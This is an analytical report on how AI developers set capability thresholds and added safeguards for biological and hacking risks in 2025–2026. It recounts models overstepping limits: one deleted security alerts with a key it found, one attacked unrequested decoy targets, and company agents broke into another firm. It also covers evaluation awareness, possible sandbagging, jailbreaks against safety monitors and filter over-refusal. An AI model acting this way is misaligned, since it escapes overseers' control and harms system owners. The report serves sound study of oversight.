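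Stricter default restrictions increase legitimate researchers' need for exceptions. When ChatGPT agent came out, OpenAI was still building a trusted-access programme for vetted organisations in biodefence and the life sciences. Members would get detailed answers to dual-use questions, but help with weaponization would remain banned. OpenAI planned a similar programme for GPT-5, called the Life Science Research Special Access Program.

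In April 2026 OpenAI went further by introducing GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for biology and drug discovery, according to its *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026). OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a programme in which the company pays for trusted developers to use the model for work such as screening and early detection of outbreaks. Programmes like these make strict public filters easier to justify if the vetting is sound. They also give selected people more capable help with biology than the public gets, and OpenAI has published little that would let outsiders judge how carefully it chooses them.

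## What did Google and other developers do with similar warnings?

In the summer of 2025, Google DeepMind couldn't rule out that a new model had reached the company's critical level for CBRN weapons, so it added safeguards and released the model. Its finding and response were much the same as Anthropic's and OpenAI's, but it published far less about how well its safeguards worked. The comparison is less informative about xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers of open-weight models, because companies that don't test thoroughly for dangerous abilities rarely have findings to act on.

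### A first warning about hacking

Google's first alert came in the first half of 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for "Cyber Uplift 1", the critical level at which a model makes high-impact cyberattacks at least ten times cheaper. The alert didn't oblige Google to add any particular safeguard, and Google concluded the model was below the critical level. In August it said it had deployed mitigations against hacking and was testing more often, but it didn't describe the mitigations.

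Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the short document that normally describes a model's tests. This seemed to break a promise Google had made at an international summit in Seoul to be open about safety testing. Google called the accusation "inaccurate" and said a fuller technical report would follow. It then published a six-page model card, which at least one governance expert found "meager", according to Fortune.

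### Deep Think and biological weapons

The closest parallel to Claude Opus 4 is Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of Gemini 2.5 that explores several hypotheses at once before it answers. Google ran its full set of tests because Deep Think differed so much from earlier Gemini 2.5 models. Google DeepMind published the results in its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* on 1 August 2025.

Deep Think beat every earlier Gemini model on three public sets of biology and chemistry questions. Google treats high scores of this kind as weak evidence of danger. Specialists also graded longer answers on biological, radiological and nuclear topics. The answers were often more detailed than earlier models' answers and sometimes more accurate, but they didn't reliably get an attacker past all the hardest steps.

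Google says it concluded that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold mainly because of the model's general abilities and an assessment by a panel of experts. Eight experts from inside Google and seven from outside worked through attack scenarios with the model, then estimated how much more likely a motivated attacker would be to succeed with its help and how much time the attacker would save. They disagreed about the attacker's chances without the model, but thought it was substantially more helpful than web searches in some parts of the process.

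So Google based the alert mostly on the judgement of 15 people, not on a score passing a fixed threshold. Their judgement was also weaker evidence than Anthropic's uplift trial, because Google's experts had to guess how people would have done without the model, and the model card doesn't give their estimates. Outside testers were less impressed. In their interim results, they credited Deep Think with better planning but found occasional errors that only an expert would notice. Those errors matter a lot because the threshold is about people who aren't experts, who would miss them.

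Google said it needed more study to determine whether Deep Think had reached the critical level, and took a "precautionary approach" in the meantime. Anthropic had done the same with Opus 4 ten weeks earlier, and OpenAI had done so with ChatGPT agent two weeks earlier.

### Which safeguards were new?

Google called its measures for Deep Think "additional mitigations". They fell into four groups:

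- training and filters meant to stop the model from giving answers that would materially help with a CBRN attack
- monitoring after the fact, in which an automated system flags conversations and people, including CBRN specialists, review them
- limits on abusive accounts, or their removal
- teams that try to break the protections, including with universal jailbreaks.

Like Anthropic and OpenAI, Google assumed that an attacker would need many exchanges with the model. It also limited how much each person could use Deep Think, which would slow an attacker down.

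Google lists many of its other safeguards as ordinary parts of developing the model, including dataset filtering, fine-tuning, training on human feedback and general safety filters. It didn't change its security, because its protection of the model weights already met the RAND level that its framework recommended for CBRN uplift 1. Anthropic, by contrast, had tightened its security for ASL-3.

It is hard to tell from the card how big a step the new measures were. Google calls the suite "planned", which suggests that at least some of the work began before the final results, but it doesn't give dates or say how many dangerous requests the filters caught or how long a jailbreak took to find. The measures may have made the model less helpful. Deep Think scored 9.9% worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro on an automated test of following instructions while staying safe, and Google admits that the model sometimes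 refused harmless requests. But this was a general test, so the CBRN filters may have had little to do with the result.

Google went further than its rules seem to have required in one respect. Its framework called for a safety case when a model reached a critical level, but Google wrote one for Deep Think when the model had only reached the alert threshold. An internal council reviewed the safety case before launch. Google didn't publish it, so outsiders can't judge whether its argument was sound.

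### A warning withdrawn

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published three months later in November, said that further analysis had confirmed Deep Think was below the critical level for CBRN risks. It also said that Gemini 3 Pro, the company's new model, hadn't reached even the alert threshold.

This was partly because Google had changed the definition of CBRN uplift 1. In the version of the framework introduced in September, the level no longer refers to help with scientific protocols. It requires uplift that leads to "additional expected harm at severe scale", and it covers attackers with medium as well as low resources. Google says the new definition is better calibrated to harm in the real world. Gemini 3 Pro didn't know less biology than its predecessors. It did significantly better than they did on LAB-Bench, particularly on questions about DNA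 cloning, and showed no significant change on the Virology Capabilities Test.

The evidence had also changed. Experts who tried to get help from Gemini 3 Pro found that it mostly saved time by summarising public information. An outside evaluator thought it might save time for people with technical training but gave less-trained people minimal help and sometimes set them back. Google also considered preliminary results from a laboratory trial run by Panoplia Laboratories, apparently the one that Hong and colleagues published the following February. That trial included Gemini 2.5 Pro but not Gemini 3 Pro.

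A laboratory trial with novices is a much better guide to danger than a quiz, so Google may well have been right to lower its estimate. But it changed the definition and the evidence at the same time, and summarised its reanalysis of Deep Think in one sentence, so nobody outside the company can tell whether Gemini 3 Pro would have reached the August threshold.

Google kept its CBRN mitigations despite a reassuring result, much as Anthropic seems to have kept Opus 4 under ASL-3. Such a result apparently isn't enough to make a developer switch off a filter it has already built.

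The same report states Google's rule for uncertain cases more clearly than before. Google applies a safety margin, and if it can't rule out that a model has reached a critical level, it labels the model as having reached that level and adds mitigations "accordingly". This is close to Anthropic's approach in 2025, although Google leaves itself more room to choose the mitigations.

### How close was Gemini 3 Pro on hacking?

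Gemini 3 Pro reached the alert threshold for hacking. It solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, while Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6. Each challenge tests a single skill at the level of an experienced professional. Google had expected these challenges to become too easy for newer models and had commissioned 13 harder ones that simulate an attack from start to finish. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them, and Google concluded that the model was below the critical level.

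A challenge counts as solved if any attempt succeeds, and Gemini 3 Pro had 75 attempts at each. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 2% of the time has about a 78% chance of solving a challenge in 75 attempts, compared with 18% in 10. Allowing so many attempts makes the 11 out of 12 less impressive and the 0 out of 13 more reassuring. Counting any success makes sense for hacking, since an attacker can often try again and usually knows when an attack has worked. Google warns that the comparison with older models isn't exact, because it gave Gemini 3 Pro better tools and more steps.

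Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the hacking alert threshold too, but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*.

### Tracked levels and stronger security

Google added Tracked Capability Levels in version 3.1 of its framework, in April 2026. They sit below the critical levels and concern harm that is "significant" but not "severe". Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis in a newsletter connected with the research institute GovAI, explains that tracked levels are thresholds with their own assessments and mitigations, unlike alerts, which are only warnings.

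Google set two tracked levels. One covers CBRN weapons, and the other, for stealth and situational awareness, covers models that might be able to undermine human control. Earlier versions of Google's framework required mitigations mainly at the critical levels, although Google said in 2025 that it also applied safeguards before models reached them. With the tracked levels, some of that practice became a requirement.

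Version 3.1 also raised the security standard for dangerous misuse. Google now supplements RAND's second level with protections against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. These protections include background checks for staff with sensitive access and a security team that can respond at any hour. The change narrows the gap with Anthropic's ASL-3 standard.

Frontier Risk welcomes both changes but finds the CBRN levels hard to tell apart, because the framework doesn't explain where significant harm ends and severe harm begins. It also objects that the framework doesn't say who can block a release, and that Google promises to involve outsiders only "as needed". These gaps matter more for Google than for a company with numerical thresholds, since both the 2025 alert and its withdrawal depended on internal judgement.

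### From "not reached" to "cannot rule out"

In July 2026, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, Helen King, said that no Gemini model had reached a critical level. Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* quotes her as saying that Google wouldn't launch a model at that level without appropriate mitigations. Her comments accompanied a new programme that gives trusted researchers and governments more access to Google's models for work on preventing and detecting biological threats.

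Google's position changed within about three months. The safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in Zvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, describes a "significant step up in capability". Google could not rule out that, without mitigations, the model was "approaching" the critical levels for hacking and biological information, and the tracked level for stealth.

"Approaching" is ambiguous here. Google had made a stronger statement about Deep Think, saying it couldn't rule out that the model had *reached* the level. The finding on Argon could be just another alert, since an alert already means that a model may be getting close, or it could be a softer way of stating the Deep Think finding. Zvi calls the report's table of thresholds "sloppy and confusing".

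| Date | Model | Hacking | CBRN weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Alert | No alert |
| August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Alert | Alert; critical level not ruled out at first |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Alert | No alert under the new definition |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | Can't rule out "approaching" the critical level | The same, for biological information |

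Google says it put new mitigations in place "in response to these capability changes", which is about as direct a causal claim as any developer has made. It first limited Argon to vetted cyber defenders through its Fairwind Program. About two weeks later, in mid-October, it made the model generally available with stronger protections. Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon* describes three layers that work in real time. The first checks each request in the context of the conversation, the second uses components inside the model to catch dangerous requests that look harmless, and the third monitors the model's reasoning and stops the conversation if it becomes harmful. Google also says Argon blocks more CBRN prompts than earlier models did.

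Some of these measures extend what Deep Think already had, such as the filters, the later review of conversations and the account bans. The real-time layers and the staged release look more like additions, and both resemble what Anthropic and OpenAI had built. Google's next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, reuses Argon's safeguards and went through the same stages. Google first released it to a subset of cyber defenders in late October, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026). *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced its general availability on 10 November.

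### How much Google now publishes

Google DeepMind's 217-page *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) came out about 18 months after the six-page card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It has separate sections on how much dangerous material the safeguards cover and how well they resist jailbreaks, for hacking as well as for chemical and biological harm. The Deep Think card had no results of this kind.

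Google's report is longer, but parts of it are still unclear. Zvi found many of its scores impossible to interpret, and says Google switched between older models in its comparisons so that Argon always came out ahead. Google keeps the details of its safeguards vague, saying they are trade secrets. Discussing Gemini 3 Pro, Zvi also complained that Google doesn't name its outside testers, who could otherwise at least confirm the basic facts when a model comes out.

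Google also found several transcripts in which Gemini 3 Pro noticed that it was in an artificial environment. Google looked for signs that the model was deliberately doing badly and found none. According to Zvi, Argon notices tests much more often. A developer that relies on low scores to rule out a danger has to be confident that the model was trying, and that confidence is getting harder to justify.

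### Developers with nothing to report

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all found something worrying in mid-2025, and all added safeguards. All three had already chosen to test in depth, set written thresholds and started preparing for a model that might reach them, so their record is limited evidence that warnings lead to action. It can't show how a reluctant developer would respond to the same result, because such a developer can avoid getting that result by not testing in depth.

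Ho and Berg noted that a worrying result brings extra work and delay, so the easiest way to comply is to run tests that are unlikely to find anything. A company that does this looks safer than a rival that tested properly and reported what it found.

The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 comparison of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI credited only Anthropic with a human uplift trial. OpenAI and Google both ran cheaper tests that year and acted on the results. Coverage also varied by type of danger. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) praises Google's detailed, publicly available tests of whether a model can evade oversight, and lists no tests in that category for DeepSeek.

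Human studies have since become more common, but mainly among the companies that already tested the most. OpenAI published its novice quizzes later that month. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues didn't include models from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu. Google says it is investing in its own laboratory trials. It also ran a study of manipulation with 610 people for Gemini 3 Pro. The model changed people's beliefs and behaviour more than written arguments did on most measures, but no more than Gemini 2.5 Pro had.

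A Google policy director says in Axios that the frontier labs agree on the need for rigorous testing before release. That may be true of the three companies with the best-documented tests, but it would overstate the agreement among all seven companies in the 2025 comparison.

### Why filters don't bind someone who has the weights

Testing matters even more for open-weight models, which DeepSeek, Zhipu and Meta have released, because most of the safeguards that developers added in 2025 can't protect them. A classifier guard runs on the developer's servers, so anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without it. A probe that reads the model's activations works only if whoever runs the model chooses to run the probe too.

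| Safeguard | What happens when someone else has the weights |
|---|---|
| Removing dangerous material from the training data | It remains in effect, though further training can restore some of the knowledge |
| Training the model to refuse | It works at first, but further training can remove it |
| Classifier guards and probes | They do nothing unless the new operator runs them |
| Monitoring and account bans | The developer sees no conversations and has no accounts to ban |
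| Rapid fixes for jailbreaks | Old copies stay as they were |

An open-weight developer that found what Google found in Deep Think would therefore have few good options. It could remove dangerous material and train the model again, keep the weights private, or release a weaker model. All three are much more burdensome than adding a filter, so such a developer has a stronger reason not to test for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI did test gpt-oss before releasing it, but judged the models to be below High, so that case doesn't show what a company would do with a bad result.

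Outsiders can partly make up for a developer that doesn't test. They can study an open-weight model more thoroughly than a closed one, since they can remove its refusals and don't need permission. But the weights are already public by then, so the developer can act on a bad result only in its next model.

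## What followed when tests found advanced hacking ability?

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI found that their newest models could break into real software, and both responded mainly by limiting who could use that ability. The evidence was much stronger than it had been for biological weapons. OpenAI first acted in February as a precaution, as it had with ChatGPT agent, but by September the company said that one of its models had reached the Critical level.

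| Model | Finding | Main new protection | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | May have reached High | Monitoring and identity checks | None: OpenAI announced both on 5 February |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in major software | Access for selected organisations only | Six weeks from first internal use (24 February) to restricted release (7 April) |
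| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | Same class of ability as Mythos Preview | Filters that make a public release possible | Nine more weeks (9 June) |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | May have reached Critical (7 August); has reached it (1 September) | Stricter refusals, wider monitoring, limited access to hacking functions | 27 days from the first finding to the start of release (3 September) |

### Why hacking differs from biology

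A computer can check whether a hack worked. In "capture the flag" tests, the tester hides a piece of text in a system, and the model can read it only by breaking in. Testers can also give a model real software and see whether it finds a zero-day vulnerability (a flaw the software's makers don't know about) and builds an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw). Biology testers can't run a similar check, because it would mean letting a novice try to grow a dangerous virus. A hacking test can therefore show that a model has an ability, while most of the biology tests could not settle whether it did.

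Being able to check exploits quickly also helps attackers. If an exploit from a jailbroken model is faulty, the attacker usually finds out at once and can ask the model to fix it, whereas a person who gets a faulty laboratory procedure from such a model may need weeks to discover the mistake.

Defenders need the same ability as attackers. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer who wants to fix the flaws or a thief who wants to exploit them. Few users of a general chatbot need to know how to modify a biological virus, but looking for flaws is a normal part of programming, so a developer that blocked the whole topic would make its coding model much less useful. It makes more sense to find out who is asking and give more help to people who can show they are defenders.

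Serious attacks consist of many steps, few of which look criminal on their own. OpenAI concluded that it could best judge the danger by looking at whole campaigns rather than single actions, so it tracks how each account behaves over time.

### A precaution in February

OpenAI had expected to need stronger protections. In its November 2025 system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI rated the model below High for hacking but predicted that others would cross the threshold "in the near future". In December, OpenAI said it was planning as though every new model could reach High. It first gave a model that rating on 5 February 2026, to GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model.

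OpenAI rates a model High for hacking if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from operating on a large scale. A model can do this by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and use of valuable flaws. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the company studied past attacks that did severe harm and found that each had required three skills. The company chose a test for each skill and set a "canary" threshold, or warning score.

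| Test | What the model must do | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional capture the flag | Find and exploit flaws in difficult challenges | Same score | Same score |
| CVE-Bench | Break into web applications reliably, without seeing the source code or a description of the flaw | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber Range | Carry out a whole attack on a simulated network | 8 of 15 scenarios | 12 of 15 scenarios |

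GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three thresholds. OpenAI considers passing them necessary for High but not sufficient, since the simulated networks had no one defending them. OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached High but couldn't rule it out. Chief executive Sam Altman was less careful on social media, calling it "our first model that hits 'high'", according to Fortune (2026).

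The new model led on CVE-Bench by only three percentage points, or about three of the 102 attempts OpenAI ran (34 challenges, three times each). OpenAI had rated GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it wasn't consistent enough, and CVE-Bench is supposed to measure consistency. If that was the test the older model failed, chance could easily have determined which model passed.

The Cyber Range result is more convincing, though also noisy. One success in 16 tries counts as a pass, and GPT-5.2-Codex passed fewer scenarios than the older GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which passed nine. The model's actions in the scenarios are better evidence than the totals. In one scenario, it set off too many alarms, found a key in a log file, used it to get into the alarm system and deleted the alerts. The testers hadn't meant this to be possible. After they blocked this route, the model tried similar tricks without success.

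Outside testing gave mixed results. Irregular, a security company, found that GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 86% of attempts at simulated network attacks, compared with 68% for GPT-5.2-Codex and 100% for the general-purpose GPT-5.2. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of Irregular's scenarios that required planning across several stages. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* describes the High label as "a conservative deployment posture", which fits these results.

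### Monitoring and trusted access

OpenAI copied the two-stage monitor it had built for biology and used the copy to sort text about cybersecurity into three groups: harmful, risky but potentially legitimate, and low-risk. On deliberately hard examples, the second stage caught 77.8% of the dangerous prompts and 88.8% of the dangerous answers. But only 24.1% of the answers it flagged belonged in the two restricted groups, a much lower share than for the biology monitor.

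According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the system sends some risky traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at hacking, instead of refusing every flagged request. Refusing them all would be intolerable with such a poor figure. Flags also add to an account's risk record. OpenAI admits that a flood of false alarms can still delay the discovery of a real attacker.

The main new measure was Trusted Access for Cyber. Any logged-in user could use the model's hacking abilities by default. People who often did high-risk work, such as penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission), had to verify their identity to keep that access. Security teams could apply for more permissive models, and OpenAI set aside $10 million in credits for defensive work. Verified users could still lose access if they repeatedly asked for help with harmful actions such as stealing data.

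The jailbreak tests were much less reassuring. In 1,375 hours, hired testers found six universal jailbreaks, about one per 229 hours, that defeated the monitor on all six sample requests. They tested the monitor on earlier models, not GPT-5.3-Codex. In a separate 2,151-hour exercise, testers found 132 cases in which the monitor failed to block forbidden material. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) developed a universal jailbreak in about ten hours that got forbidden answers to 78% of a set of test requests, with up to 200 tries at each.

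OpenAI released the model anyway and planned to fix the problems. It argued that such jailbreaks are hard to find and that account monitoring would still catch the people who use them. An attacker who needs 200 tries does create many chances for detection, but this argument relies on the monitor detecting the attempts, and the testers had defeated the monitor.

OpenAI extended the approach in the spring with GPT-5.4 Thinking, which it says was its first general-purpose model with the High protections for hacking. In April it added more tiers of trusted access and GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version it had trained for extra hacking ability and reserved for the most thoroughly vetted defenders. It planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do to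 verifying who uses them.

### Why Anthropic held back Mythos Preview

Anthropic took a much more restrictive approach on 7 April, when it announced that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. It had started using an early version internally on 24 February. Anthropic reports in the system card that the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers with very little human guidance.

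The standard tests had become nearly useless. Anthropic ran 35 challenges from Cybench, a public set, and Mythos Preview solved every one in all ten trials. On CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks in which a model must reproduce known flaws in open-source software, it scored 83%, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6.

The clearest change was in building exploits. Opus 4.6 had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so reliably and could use four flaws, while Opus 4.6 could use only one. The test left out some of the browser's defences, including the sandbox that contains a break-in. Even so, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) calls this ability one of Anthropic's main reasons for holding the model back. They were most worried that Mythos Preview could combine several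 partial exploits into a complete attack.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents Project Glasswing as Anthropic's response to these findings. The project gave the model to organisations that build or protect widely used software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, more than 40 others also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

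Anthropic's policy didn't require the restriction. Its 2025 rules had set no threshold for hacking, and Anthropic says the decision "does not stem from" its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic deserves credit for restricting the release in response to a test result anyway, but it would have broken no commitment in that policy by deciding the other way.

The safeguards relied almost entirely on restricting access to approved users. Probes monitored three kinds of activity: prohibited uses such as making computer worms, high-risk uses such as building exploits, and ordinary uses such as looking for flaws. The probes didn't block any of this activity, because approved users needed to do much of it.

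### The UK institute's tests

The AI Security Institute's results supported Anthropic's claims, with limits. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also used "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6.

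The simulated network was an easy target because it had no active defenders and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks once it had access to them, but the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The model also failed to finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial control systems. In other outside tests that Anthropic reports, the model couldn't find a new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

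A month later, AISI tested a newer version. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, quotes the institute's finding that the model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The earlier version had finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, and with so few attempts the difference could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.37). The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of progress because no model had finished that simulation before.

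In November 2025, AISI estimated that AI hacking ability was doubling every eight months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. By February it had shortened this estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then both did substantially better than the faster trend predicted, though it was unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

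Sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating the danger. One of their arguments, described by Epoch AI, was that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, yet its launch caused no catastrophe. This is a fair point against the most alarming predictions. But OpenAI treated its models of that period as High and released them with monitoring and restrictions, so their record is a poor guide to what an unprotected model would have done. A few weeks without a known catastrophe are also weak evidence, because victims may take months to notice a careful break-in.

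### One model under two names

Anthropic kept Mythos-level ability from the public for nine weeks. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 to the organisations that already had Mythos Preview. The two are the same model with different safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic lifted some safeguards for Mythos 5 and was deploying it in collaboration with the US government.

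Classifiers can flag requests to Fable 5 about hacking, biology, chemistry and a few other sensitive subjects. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a report from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the system then refuses the request or passes it to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user. Anthropic later extended this fallback to requests for help building frontier AI models, which it had first handled differently.

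This arrangement lets Anthropic sell its best model without training a second one. But the public model has all the abilities of the restricted one, so a good jailbreak is more useful to an attacker. Anyone can sign up for Fable 5 and start looking for a way past the filters, whereas an outsider had to get into an approved organisation's account to reach Mythos Preview.

Axios notes how quickly Anthropic went from considering no existing safeguard good enough to releasing a public version. It is unclear how much of that change came from better filters and how much from greater willingness to rely on them. Some of the work was clearly under way in April, when Anthropic already had the probes and had said that a public release would block all prohibited uses and most high-risk ones, even though some users would have legitimate reasons for asking.

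Zvi reports that the safeguards flagged about 5% of ordinary requests, and he was annoyed that he couldn't ask Fable about its own system card. But he also defends the filters in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, arguing that without them the public would have had to use Opus for every request, so falling back to Opus for one request in 20 is still an improvement.

Anthropic has since relaxed the rules a little. According to the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Claude Fable 5.1 blocks the same risky exchanges as Fable 5 but, like Claude Opus 5, lets users look for flaws in source code. Anthropic made this change even though the underlying model was at least as good at hacking as Mythos 5. The change makes sense if finding flaws mostly helps people who have the code and can repair it, but many attackers can read open-source code too.

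### Astra and the Critical level

After a few days of tests on an unreleased model, Astra, OpenAI decided on the evening of 6 August that it couldn't rule out the Critical level. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). No earlier OpenAI model had come as close to Critical in any field.

A model is Critical for hacking if it meets either of two conditions:

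- It can find zero-day vulnerabilities of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems and build working exploits for them, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out entirely new attacks on well-defended targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI's rules committed it to halting development of a Critical model until it knew what safeguards would be adequate. In August it paused only the work on Astra that failed to meet its new security controls. The commitment arguably didn't apply yet, because OpenAI hadn't determined that Astra was Critical, only that it couldn't rule this out.

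Most of the new protections concerned OpenAI's own computers. Earlier safeguards dealt with customers who might misuse a finished model, but a model that can hack may do damage while its developer is still training it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that by 18 August the company had moved risky work into stronger sandboxes and begun arranging its networks so that one compromised part couldn't reach the internet by itself. Many Astra projects were still waiting to move to the new environments.

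OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of the models. Small classifiers read a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. From 7 August OpenAI required this monitoring whenever Astra used tools. It adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers, far more than Anthropic's newer biology filters add.

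The finding about Astra was only part of the reason for this work. OpenAI had already tightened its controls after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, an incident that didn't involve Astra. OpenAI says that break-in led it to pause some frontier training for two weeks.

### From "cannot rule out" to "meets"

OpenAI took 25 days to reach a firm conclusion. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, the company says that the model meets the Critical threshold.

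Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can build exploits for known flaws. Because the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI made a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Astra took control far more often than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, while generating much less text. During the test, it also found and used two previously unreported flaws.

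Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra built a complete attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. On the operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary account to full control.

This is far better evidence than developers had for any biological threshold, though it doesn't quite meet the definition. The first condition refers to "many" critical systems, and the published examples cover two. OpenAI also doesn't say how much the experts guided the model, which matters because the definition excludes human help. The company may well have stronger results that it can't safely publish.

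For customers, OpenAI mostly strengthened Astra's own refusals. On a set of hacking jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate classifiers check what Astra doesn't refuse. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September but limited its advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers. It planned to admit more defenders later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

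### Does Astra stay within its instructions?

OpenAI also tested whether the models would launch attacks that nobody had asked for. It gave them its hardest exploit-building tasks and planted decoy targets in the surrounding systems that they could attack instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. In another test, an automatic reviewer blocked one of the model's actions, and Astra never tried to get around the block.

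OpenAI cautions that the decoy test ran without its hacking safeguards, so the results don't show how either model behaves in normal use. A developer's own tests are also limited evidence of how a model will act in situations nobody thought to test.

OpenAI trains its models to behave well and uses monitoring as a second layer of protection. Classifiers check the released model's reasoning and actions, and automatically stop activity that may be unauthorised. The company hopes future models will behave well enough never to trigger the classifiers.

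Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned these safeguards may also interrupt legitimate tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, especially long ones. In ChatGPT, a user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through the API stops.

### Are defenders locked out?

Restricted access can leave defenders without the tools they need. Project Glasswing started with roughly 50 organisations, while almost every organisation runs software that someone might attack. Even with access, some defenders, such as hospitals and volunteer programmers, may not be able to afford enough computing. Mythos Preview got further in the AISI simulation the more computing it used, up to the limit the institute set. In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, Willison (2026) quotes the writer Drew Breunig's conclusion from this result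 that, to secure a system, defenders must spend more on finding flaws than attackers will spend on exploiting them.

Anthropic's best reply is that most defenders don't need the model themselves. If an operating system's makers fix a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits, so a few well-chosen partners can protect a very large number of people. The credits and donations help with the cost. The argument is weaker for software an organisation wrote for itself, because nobody else will check it. OpenAI's wider programme suits such organisations better. AISI points out that ordinary precautions, such as installing updates promptly and using strong access controls, would help against the attacks it saw.

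Wider access also brings risks. OpenAI acknowledges that a criminal might pass its identity checks, a banned user might return under another name, or an attacker might split an attack into steps that each look harmless. Anthropic's short list of partners makes all three less likely but leaves out many more legitimate users. It seems reasonable to start with a short list when an ability is new and extend it as monitoring improves. Both companies now do roughly this with their strongest models.

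### What is a short head start worth?

Restrictions by one company also achieve little if its competitors soon offer the same ability. OpenAI wrote in February that many models good at hacking would soon be widely available, including open-weight ones. GPT-5.5 came out in the same month as Mythos Preview and matched it on several tests. If hacking ability doubles every 4.7 months, the nine weeks before Fable 5 came out were less than half of that doubling time. An open-weight model of the same strength would have no account checks or monitoring.

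Hacking also differs from biology in a way that favours restriction, because software flaws can be fixed faster than people can be protected against a new virus. Once a programmer fixes a flaw and users install the update, a stronger model released the next month can't use it. So even a few weeks in which only defenders have the best tools can permanently remove some of the danger.

But the head start only helps if people fix the flaws. Anthropic says Mythos Preview found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities. For each one, people have to check the report, write a fix and persuade users to install it, and none of these steps automatically gets faster when a model finds more flaws.

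## Did developers change the rules instead of adding safeguards?

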